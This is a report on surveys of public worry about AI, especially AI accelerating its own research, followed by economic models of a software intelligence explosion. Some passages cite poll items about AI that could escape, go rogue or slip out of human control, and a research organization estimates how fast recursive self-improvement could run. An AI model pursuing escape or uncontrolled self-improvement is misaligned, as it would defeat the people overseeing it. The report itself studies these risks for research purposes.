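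Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, ending on September 20, in which 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be bad. The 55% is lower than Quinnipiac's 77% largely because many people gave neither answer. Of those who took a side, 81% favored slowing down.

Support was higher still, at 86%, when Quinnipiac asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. Many people seem willing to accept slower progress without regarding speed itself as the danger.

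### What people bring up themselves

People ticking boxes may flag harms they had never thought about before. Open-ended questions avoid this, because respondents have to supply the worry themselves.

In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults from its probability panel to rate the risks of AI for society. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% rated them high or very high. Pew asked these people for their main reason and sorted their answers into categories, sometimes more than one per answer. Of this group, 27% wrote about AI eroding human skills and connections, 18% about the accuracy of information, 17% about people's ability to control AI, and 11% about crime and other misuse.

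Since only the 57% who saw high risks answered this question, the 17% of them who mentioned control are just under 10% of all adults. One of them, a man in his sixties, expected the technology to "advance rapidly and outpace our ability to anticipate outcomes", both good and bad, and thought society would regulate it too slowly. This is close to acceleration worry, except that he didn't say AI would help develop AI. Pew picked his answer as an illustration, so it's unclear how many others wrote something similar.

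Job loss came first on Anthropic's list but isn't among the four reasons Kennedy and colleagues discuss. Pew asked about risks to society and Anthropic asked about personal concerns, which may explain some of the difference. Still, if such a widespread worry can be missing from the leading answers when people must think of their own, people's failure to mention acceleration is weak evidence that they don't worry about it.

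Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* collected many more open-ended answers. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview with a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The interviewer asked them whether AI could develop in ways that would go against their vision or values. Claude then sorted the answers into categories, often placing one person's answer in several. The most common concern was unreliability (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Existential risk, which included AI becoming uncontrollable or superintelligent, was the least common of the 13 main categories (6.7%). More people (11.7%) were concerned that AI is too restricted.

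None of these categories is about AI speeding up its own development. Claude would probably have put answers about that under existential risk or under governance, which 14.7% mentioned. In one governance answer, an Australian marketer asked how anyone can develop something responsibly "when you have yet to understand its capabilities". That uncertainty is one reason people worry about acceleration, but the question would also apply to a technology that only humans were developing.

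These interviews are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. The participants liked AI enough to use Claude and give it an interview, and they had already described what they hoped AI would do for them, which probably led them to think of practical disappointments. Someone who has just talked about getting home earlier, for example, is likely to think next of the hours they spend checking AI's mistakes. Some participants also hoped for speed. A software engineer in Poland, whose daughter has a neural disorder, wanted AI acceleration to help find a cure.

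For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), the polling firm Slingshot Strategies recorded spoken answers from 1,087 American adults between March 23 and April 3. Asked how they felt about AI in general, they most often worried about lack of regulation, job loss and the erosion of truth. A few said, without prompting, that even the people building AI don't seem to feel in control, which comes close to worry about AI speeding up AI development.

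| Survey | When people answered | How they answered | Most common concern | Closest concern to acceleration worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues (Pew) | June 2025 | Own words, from the 57% who saw high risks | Erosion of skills and connections, 27% | Control of AI, 17% |
| Anthropic Public Record | November–December 2025 | List of 20 harms | Job loss, 64% | AI "going rogue", between 25% and 50% |
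| Anthropic's interviews | December 2025 | Own words, Claude users only | Unreliability, 26.7% | Existential risk, 6.7% |
| Slingshot Strategies | March–April 2026 | Own words, spoken | Regulation, jobs and truth (no shares given) | AI's builders not in control, "a few" people |

The percentages in different rows aren't comparable, because selecting harms from a list is much quicker than describing them. All four surveys took place before the Hugging Face break-in became public.

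### Strong fears and low priorities

Fear of AI in general was high by autumn 2026. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), Chapman University's annual survey of fears found that Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of cyberterrorism, climate change or running short of money. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026), apparently citing the same survey, reports that fear of AI outranked fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill or dying.

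That comparison is probably less dramatic than it sounds. A ranking of fears is usually based on how many people say they fear each thing, so it doesn't show that AI frightens anyone more than a parent's cancer would. People whose relatives are healthy may not think much about illness when they fill in a questionnaire, while AI has been in the news all month. The AI fears that Marketplace mentions are about politics and the economy, which makes them closer to worries about specific harms than to worry about acceleration.

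AI did much worse as a political issue in January 2026, when it ranked 29th of 39 issues in polling by Blue Rose Research. The Hugging Face break-in and the calls for a slowdown came in the nine months between the two surveys, so some of the contrast may reflect a real change. But people can also fear something without wanting politicians to deal with it before the cost of living. Acceleration was presumably a priority for even fewer voters, since it is only one of many reasons to care about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes how data centers also brought AI into the autumn's election campaigns, but a voter can oppose a data center without having any opinion about AI research.

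The September AP-NORC poll allows a more direct comparison between jobs and control, because it asked how important it was for the government to pursue various goals on AI. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many said so about protecting workers. About half said the same about promoting innovation. On this measure, people care about loss of control roughly as much as they care about jobs. But respondents could rate both goals as very important, so someone who would put jobs well ahead if forced to choose could give the same answers as someone who cares equally about both.

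### Differences by party, age and use of AI

Worry about AI taking jobs barely depends on party. In the Anthropic Public Record, 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans had this worry, and it was the top fear for both. By September 2026, the parties were more divided over AI risk in general. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious."

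Worry about jobs may also have become more partisan since 2025, so these two surveys alone don't show that one kind of worry divides the parties more than another. The AP-NORC poll is more helpful because it covered several issues at once. The parties were far apart on the pace of AI, but most people in both agreed that it was important to protect workers and keep AI under human control. President Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have widened the gap on pace, while hardly anyone in politics argues for losing control of AI.

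Age affects the kind of worry as well as the amount. In March 2026, seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs, and Generation Z was the most pessimistic, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In YouGov's May poll (2026), young adults were more likely than older ones to worry about jobs they depend on, but also more likely to think AI would bring economic gains for everyone. Kennedy and colleagues found that 61% of adults under 30 expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those 65 and older.

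Older people were more concerned about pace in May, but the age pattern had reversed in the September AP-NORC poll. The May pattern fits the idea that people worry most about what could happen to them, since retired people have no job to lose and may notice the general speed of change instead.

Results on income and education seem to conflict. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reports that 56% of people with household incomes under $50,000 worried about losing jobs they depend on, against 47% of those earning more. But in Anthropic's survey, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job loss than people who hadn't gone beyond high school. Differences between the questions may explain this. A well-paid lawyer might name job loss as a concern because AI can draft contracts, yet feel confident that the household would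 cope.

People who use AI a lot tend to worry less about specific harms. Among those who used it daily at work, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. Anthropic also found that the 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and in private were less worried than the public about all 20 harms, and much less inclined to want AI development slowed or stopped. Using AI may not be the cause, because people who dislike it tend to avoid it. Nearly two thirds of these heavy users described themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public.

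General worry about AI seems less closely tied to how much people use it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that half of Americans were worried about AI in August 2026, as were 48% of daily users. The first figure includes daily users, so the gap between them and other Americans must be somewhat larger than 2 points. People can learn from using a chatbot what it gets wrong in their own job, but they learn very little about what AI companies do with their agents.

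### Dread and the unknown

Psychologists have long studied why some dangers alarm people more than others that kill more often. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Paul Slovic described research in which people rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new or how controllable they seemed. Ratings of many of these qualities were correlated, so statistical analysis could reduce them to two main dimensions.

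Slovic called one dimension "dread". A hazard scores high on it if people feel they can't control it, if it could kill many people at once, or if its risks and benefits fall on different people. He called the other "unknown". A hazard scores high on this if people can't observe it, if it is new, if its effects are delayed, or if science doesn't yet understand it well. Nuclear weapons scored very high on dread, and genetic engineering scored very high on the unknown.

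Job loss would probably score low on the unknown, because workers can see it happen and machines have replaced people for centuries. It would score in the middle on dread. It rarely kills, but workers can't do much to prevent it, and the profits go to someone else.

Acceleration would score near the top on the unknown because it happens inside a few companies, its effects on everyone else come later, and experts disagree about where it leads. Its score on dread depends on the outcome people imagine. They have nothing to dread from better phones every six months, but they may dread a machine that nobody can switch off as much as nuclear war. These placements follow from Slovic's definitions, and a survey that asked people to rate both hazards might give different results.

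In Slovic's research, the more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. How little was known about the hazard mattered much less. This would explain why more Britons in ControlAI's poll wanted to ban AI that could escape than AI that could improve itself. An escaped AI is frightening to imagine, whereas self-improvement is mostly unfamiliar. Slovic's findings also suggest that worry about acceleration would grow if people connected automated AI research with a particular catastrophe, even if they learned nothing new about how fast AI was advancing.

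Dread can't explain why job loss tops Anthropic's list, because extinction is far more dreadful. Anthropic asked which harms concerned people personally, and many may have thought job loss was more likely to happen to them. Slovic's dimensions of risk seem more useful for explaining which AI systems people want to ban than what they worry about day to day.

Slovic also argued that a small accident can cause a huge public reaction if people take it as a sign of worse to come. His best-known example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody outright but greatly increased opposition to nuclear power. A train crash can kill dozens and change little because people believe they understand trains. The Hugging Face break-in looks similar to Three Mile Island, since it did little damage but led to front-page warnings about AI as a whole.

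The polls only partly support this comparison. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who said AI was having a negative impact on society reached 39%, the highest since March, but the 3-point rise from a month earlier could be due to chance. Perhaps a break-in at a company most people had never heard of had little effect on their daily lives, even if it changed what they thought about AI's future.

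### A separate belief or general distrust?

If most people tell a pollster that they worry about AI speeding up AI development, they might believe that this is already happening and that its results can't be predicted. Or they might dislike AI and distrust the companies that make it, and so express worry about anything the pollster mentions.

Distrust is widespread enough to produce such a result. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said the companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Anthropic found that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, fewer than trusted the federal government. Gallup (2026) also found that 27% trusted businesses in general to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year before.

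Quinnipiac found that 74% distrust the leaders and 73% are concerned about human survival, but these aren't necessarily the same people. Distrust alone could account for the concern if the 24% who trusted the leaders were also the 25% who weren't concerned about survival. But if those two groups didn't overlap at all, nearly everyone who trusted the leaders would be concerned anyway, and the concern would need another explanation. Quinnipiac could settle this by publishing how concerned the trusting 24% were.

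Some people clearly hold this belief separately from any dislike of AI. The 1,171 AI company employees who asked for tools to pace automated AI research had chosen to work for these companies, so dislike of AI is an unlikely explanation for their worry. They may distrust competitors, but their statement was about how hard the acceleration is to predict.

How much the public's answers vary from one risk to another may be the best clue to whether people are judging each risk separately or expressing a general attitude. In Anthropic's survey, 64% of respondents worried about job loss, but most harms worried less than half. If general distrust had determined the answers, the percentages would have been much closer together. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, by contrast, the scores for six risks of superhuman AI were all within 5 points of one another. The surveys asked different questions, so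 this is far from proof, but it suggests that people have real opinions about harms they can picture and rely on a general attitude when a risk is abstract.

Differences by age, however, suggest that the question about pace measures something besides general dislike of AI. If people had only one general attitude to AI, the age group most worried about jobs should also have been the most worried about pace, but in May 2026 it wasn't. But those answers could reflect a feeling that life is changing too quickly, rather than any thought of AI research.

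Distrust of AI companies can also be part of why people worry about acceleration. Someone who expects AI to speed up AI development has less reason to worry if they trust the companies to stop when they should than if they think the companies care only about profit. The share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers. Because people are usually angry at someone, this rise suggests that the makers of AI are a growing part of what bothers them.

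Few people seem to have come up with the worry that AI could speed up its own development by themselves. In mid-2025, about a tenth of adults gave control of AI as a main reason for seeing high risks, and only some of them can have meant this. More people may have the idea now. By September 2026, 69% of respondents told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

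## How wording and information change the answers

People who first heard in 2026 that AI might speed up its own development have had little time to form a firm opinion about it. Researchers can test how firm an opinion is by changing the wording of a question or by telling people more before they answer. So far they have done this mostly for opinions on AI policy and the risk of extinction. Safety rules tend to keep majority support in these tests, but support for outright bans depends heavily on what alternative the question offers.

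### Bans and their alternatives

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels and had them choose between two policies at a time. In one pairing, 57% chose a ban on new data centers in their community over data centers with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was data centers with guardrails, such as safety requirements and retraining for workers, 38% chose the identically worded ban.

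Support fell even further for a ban on building anything more powerful than today's AI until research proves it safe. Of the respondents, 63% preferred the ban to no regulation, but only 21% preferred it to mandatory safety measures. Most of the ban's supporters apparently wanted some kind of control over AI and chose the ban when nothing milder was available.

The same may be true of self-improving AI. ControlAI's figure for Britons who would prohibit it was also 63%, but they were judging the ban by itself. Some might have preferred an alternative such as outside inspection of automated research.

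The American comparison isn't a clean experiment. The AI Policy Institute says it showed different versions of several questions to different parts of its sample, but its *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full wording and results, lists no separate sample sizes for these pairs. The same people may have answered all of these questions, and someone who had just rejected unregulated data centers may have seen guardrails as a welcome concession.

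Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that 61% of Americans opposed a local data center in June and July, up 12 points in four months. This is close to the institute's 57%, so people may assume there will be no safeguards unless a pollster mentions them. Over the same period, the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%, so opinion on regulation in general seems more stable than opinion on any particular ban.

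### Eight questions about oversight

Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across the AI Policy Institute's eight "framings." Each framing was a different proposal, so the range reflects both the effect of wording and what people think of each proposal.

Support was lowest, at 59%, for letting government experts test advanced models for national security risks before release. Respondents had just read that critics think this could slow American AI and give the government too much influence over companies. Support was highest, at 78%, for mandatory safety measures when the alternative was to leave AI developers unregulated and hold users fully responsible for illegal activity. Only 8% chose that alternative, and a less extreme one would probably have attracted more people. When the choice was between required and voluntary government review, 65% chose required and 22% chose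 voluntary.

Still, a majority supported oversight every time, and opposition never exceeded 24%. The exact level of support depends on the question, but the majority is hard to attribute to one clever wording.

### Why agree/disagree questions score higher

The institute's highest figures came from three agree-or-disagree statements. Among respondents, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. Respondents also agreed, by 82% to 8%, that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate they can control it.

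None of these statements came with a counterargument, and all three scored higher than all eight oversight questions, partly because they are hard to oppose. To disagree with the last one, a person has to accept companies building something they may not be able to control. The statement about Congress also contains two claims, so someone who only wants Congress to look into the matter also has to agree that the risk is serious.

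Another reason is acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement they read. Suppose 70% of the public really agree with a statement, 20% disagree and 10% have no view. If a fifth of each group agree with everything, the poll will show 76% agreement. A pollster can detect this by giving half the sample the opposite statement. In this example, 36% would agree with it, and the two figures would add up to 112%, when they could not exceed 100% if nobody agreed with both statements.

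Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. This probably inflates the 82% agreement figure, but it's unlikely to have created the majority. Nearly two thirds of respondents would have to agree with anything for agreement among the rest to be below half.

Poll questions that use the word "control" can also get very different answers. In a Fox News poll a few days after the institute's, 79% of voters said they control technology, while 20% said technology controls them (*Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, Fox News, 2026). This is consistent with the 84% who agreed about the risk of losing control of AI, because people can feel in charge of their own phones and still worry about what AI companies will build.

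### What happens after a briefing

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tries to find out what people think once they know more. Respondents read a briefing and rate arguments for and against each proposal before giving their recommendation. Experts on both sides review the text beforehand to check that it is balanced and uses the strongest arguments.

In February 2024, 3,610 registered voters went through this process for AI (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*). The briefing covered the fear that highly autonomous AI could become uncontrollable and cause massive harm, and some experts' view that this fear is unrealistic and without evidence. The voters then considered a treaty requiring that humans always be able to shut down large-scale AI, with an international agency to carry out inspections. Majorities found the arguments on both sides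 convincing, but many more voters were convinced by the argument in favor, and 77% supported the treaty.

The Program for Public Consultation repeated most of the exercise with 1,202 adults in 2025 (*Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In February 2026, it described similar proposals to 2,509 adults in a sentence or two each, without a briefing or arguments (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

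| Proposal | 2024, after briefing | 2025, after briefing | 2026, no briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government test for new AI that makes important decisions about people | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Government audits of such AI already in use | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| New federal agency for AI | 74% | Not asked | 80% |
| Labels on deepfakes | 83% | 80% | 86% |
| Treaty to regulate large-scale AI | 77% | Not asked | 77% |
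| Treaty to ban autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% | 79% |

The figures without a briefing are all within 6 points of those with one, and the two briefed surveys differ from each other by as much as 7. Hearing both sides seems to change overall support for these policies very little. However, the Program for Public Consultation didn't randomly assign people to read a briefing, and opinion could have changed between surveys. Its *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* also explains that the 2026 questions were chosen because they had won support from both parties in earlier surveys. Arguments might have had more effect on support for less popular proposals.

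An AI Policy Institute poll suggests that a single good counterargument can still matter. The institute asked about working with other countries on shared AI safety standards, after telling respondents that opponents fear China would carry on without restrictions. Only 55% were in favor, compared with 77% for the treaty in the unbriefed Maryland survey. Part of the gap comes from the 19% of the institute's respondents who weren't sure, since almost everyone in the Maryland survey took a side. Without them, support in the institute's poll rises to 68%. The remaining 9 points could come from the argument about China or from the difference between a treaty and shared standards.

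The Maryland surveys also show how readily people accept an argument. In 2025, 83% were convinced by the argument that the government should act early because AI could harm millions of people, "even in ways we can't yet anticipate". The next argument was that the government should act only when there is clear evidence of a problem, and 60% found that convincing too, so at least 43% were convinced by both. Some of them may have seen merit on each side, while others may have agreed out of habit. A pollster who showed people only the first argument could easily overstate how much they fear unforeseeable harms.

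### Before and after a talk at Harvard

Information had a more visible effect on an audience at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions at the end.

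*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an audience's estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Of the roughly 180 people at the event, 89 answered both before and after it. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

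The average rose by only about 6 points, from 51% to 57%, which is less than the 20-point jump this seems to suggest. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Estimates moved most among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 9 of whom raised their estimate and none of whom lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and 2 lowered it.

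People who attend a talk about a book with that title aren't typical of the public. Before the talk, the attendees' median estimate was already around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. There was no comparison group, and some attendees may have felt they ought to sound more worried after listening to Soares, a co-author of the study. The result for newcomers may still be relevant to worry about AI speeding up AI development. Few people know much about AI research automation, so their answers could shift a good deal once they hear about it, although 15 people at one event are weak evidence for that.

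Arguments about extinction may have less effect on people who didn't choose to hear them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk haven't mobilized the public for long, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They mention exponential growth bias as one obstacle. This is the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling, and it would make an intelligence explosion especially hard to picture.

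### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

Some critics think talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

Participants were randomly assigned to groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential risk. Others read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI is capable of causing. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how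 large the impact would be. In the third, they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests, a few will look significant by chance. The last column shows whether each effect remained statistically significant after they corrected for this.

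| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
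| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just short |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

An effect of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one step on the five-point scale. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings for those harms should have fallen. They fell only in the second experiment, and the drop didn't recur in the larger third one. There, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. This fits the surveys in which job loss ranks above AI going rogue.

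So a person's worries about AI don't seem to compete for a fixed amount of attention, at least right after the person reads a few headlines. Institutions may be different, because regulators who spend time on extinction risk have less time for fraud. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show whether talk of existential risk affects funding and regulators' priorities.

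### Do sponsors steer the results?

Many AI polls come from organizations with a cause, which can influence what they ask and which results they publicize. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors light regulation of technology, accuses Blue Rose Research in *Polling as Propaganda* of producing a messaging document for the Democratic Party. ITIF says the last slide of Blue Rose's report describes which rhetoric increases support for Democrats.

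ITIF's best example is a question that makes people choose between helping American workers, even if that limits tech companies' profits, and giving those companies incentives, even if they profit while eliminating jobs. Neither option fits the view that new technology will eventually make workers richer. ITIF also objects to an advertisement Blue Rose tested, which claimed that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. The objection is fair, but it would cast doubt on the opinion figures only if people saw the advertisement before answering.

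Another complaint is that Blue Rose highlighted the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful and buried a nearly even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) about AI's future. Both results can be accurate, since the questions are about different things, but a reader who saw only the first would get a distorted picture. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from Britain, where 28% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits than risks, and 43% thought the two were equal. Without the 43%, pessimists look dominant.

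ITIF accepts that people's economic worries are real. Its criticism also does little to undermine Blue Rose's figure on the pace of AI, because Pew, which is nonpartisan, had found a larger share saying AI was moving too fast a month earlier.

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, has tried to answer this kind of criticism in advance. It says it pairs policies with the strongest objections to them and publishes the full wording of every question, but the three agree/disagree statements didn't include any objections. In 2023 it also paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and the results were close. This supports the reliability of the institute's panel but doesn't test its wording, because YouGov used the same words.

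A better defense is that independent pollsters, using their own wording, often get similar results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% of respondents from a probability panel wanted more regulation. Even among people who expected AI's impact to be very positive, 43% said the government had done too little. The institute found Democrats and Republicans only 2 to 6 points apart on its main safety questions, and Annenberg also found AI regulation less polarized than other policy areas. Quinnipiac found more concern than excitement about AI in March, as the institute did in June (56% to 18%).

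Independent surveys can still have weak samples. Dreksler and colleagues examined a database of AI opinion surveys, 92% of them academic. Among the surveys where they could tell how respondents were recruited, only 18% used probability samples, while 43% recruited people online without quotas or weighting to make the sample more representative.

Sponsored and independent polls agree on regulation and general concern about AI. But nearly all the figures on AI improving itself come from groups that campaign for stricter rules, so there is little independent evidence to check them against.

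### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured how much people's worry changed after they were told about AI research automation. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines were about existential risk, and the Maryland briefing was about AI that humans can't control. Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey included the argument for an intelligence explosion, but every respondent read it, so there was no comparison group. Researchers also rarely ask about feelings. Only 4% of the questions in the database that Dreksler and colleagues used were about emotional responses to AI.

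An experiment could randomly assign people to read one of three texts of similar length. The first would describe recent AI progress without mentioning how companies achieve it. The second would explain that AI agents now write much of the code and monitor training runs, while people still set the priorities. The third would add the main reasons to expect, and to doubt, that this will speed up progress.

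Afterwards, everyone would say how worried they are that progress in AI will have unpredictable results. This question shouldn't mention AI's role in building AI, because the experiment is meant to withhold that information from the first group. With about 1,600 people in each group, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 percentage points.

If readers of the second text worried more than readers of the first, learning about AI research automation would itself cause worry. If readers of the third text worried less than readers of the second, some of the second group's worry would come from hearing about the practice without the reasons for doubt. The researchers should ask everyone again a few weeks later, because worry that fades within days is weak evidence of what people will want from their government.

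## Models of AI speeding up its own development

The writer of the third text for that experiment would have to explain why automating AI research might speed up progress and why it might not. Economists have turned I. J. Good's argument into equations that can help explain both possibilities. In the simplest version, whether AI keeps speeding up its own development depends on one number, the returns to research, and current estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. That version leaves out the compute that experiments need, and this need may be the best reason to doubt that the speedup could continue.

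### The feedback equation

Let *R* be all the research effort that has gone into AI software so far, and let *A* be software efficiency, the amount of AI work a company gets from a given amount of compute. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good AI researcher. With both measured as multiples of their starting values, the model assumes that

A = R^r

The exponent *r*, the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. If *r* = 2, doubling that total makes the software four times as efficient.

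Now suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to *A*, so total effort grows at the rate

dR/dt = c × A

where *c* is a constant. To double *A*, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), because raising that factor to the power *r* gives 2. The second doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the first. But at each stage of the second doubling, there are twice as many AI researchers as at the same stage of the first. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers shows that each doubling takes

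2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, this is less than 1, and progress speeds up. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The table assumes that the first one takes 12 months.

| | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5 | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | 1.5 months | 4.4 years |
| r = 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
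| r = 0.7 | 16 months | 22 months | 14.5 years | 53 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. Even with *r* = 1.5, the doublings couldn't keep getting shorter forever. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that *r* must eventually drop below 1, because AI will run into computational and physical limits. A value above 1 today means progress would speed up for a while, and how far it got would depend on how much room for improvement remained.

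The starting pace matters too. Suppose millions of AI researchers cut the time for the first doubling of efficiency from 12 months to 2. Even with *r* = 0.7, efficiency would double five times in about 20 months, compared with five years at one doubling a year. To anyone outside the company, this would look like a sudden leap, although each doubling would take longer than the last.

### How large is r?

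Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over a period when both grew steadily. If efficiency triples each year while effort doubles, efficiency doubles about 1.6 times for each doubling of effort, so *r* is about 1.6.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded from such evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, added three more quantities to the model: how much progress jumps when AI first takes over the research, how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, and how much less each extra AI researcher contributes when many work in parallel. In a summary on the website of Forethought, the research group behind both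 papers, Davidson and Houlden estimated a roughly 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

Davidson and Houlden call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. Their estimate of how far software can improve before reaching its limits is especially uncertain, because it is based on interviews in which people guessed how large future gains might be. In a discussion on the LessWrong forum, one of the authors accepted that the range should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

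*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares the Forethought figures with several others and adds a new estimate. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made two of the others for Epoch AI in 2025, and in 2024 Ege Erdil and colleagues made one from the history of chess programs. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula above to each central estimate, again assuming that the first doubling takes 12 months.

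| Estimate | Data | r | Range | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Efficiency doubling times in various domains | None given | 1–4 | 2.5–10 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 6.3 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.5 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 5.7 years |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 21 years |
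| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 8.2 years |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one has a range entirely above 1. The ranges are so wide that the central estimates mean little by themselves. Across Tadepalli's range, the time needed for ten doublings varies from less than three years to more than 3,500 years.

Much of this spread comes from disagreement about how fast software has been improving. In one of the four sources Tadepalli combines, the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance falls 3.2-fold every year. In another, efficiency rose only 2.6-fold in total from 2012 to 2023. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have recently grown about 2.4-fold a year, so the first source alone would give an *r* of about 1.4 and the second an *r* of about 0.1.

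The second figure is so low because it leaves out improvements that depend on scale, which made up the large majority of the gains. For example, Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains to models trained with a lot of compute but fairly small gains to others. Past estimates of *r* come from years when compute was growing fast, so they may include gains that needed more chips as well as better software. With a fixed stock of chips, *r* could be lower than in the table.

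Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer another explanation. Developers may have found improvements that suit large amounts of compute because they were looking for them, knowing more compute was coming. If the supply of compute stopped growing, they might look for and find other kinds instead.

The estimates of *r* could also be too low. Chan and colleagues point out that most of them leave out gains made after pretraining, such as better use of tools. The estimates also treat a smarter AI as equivalent to a larger number of AIs. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, the estimates undervalue improvements in quality.

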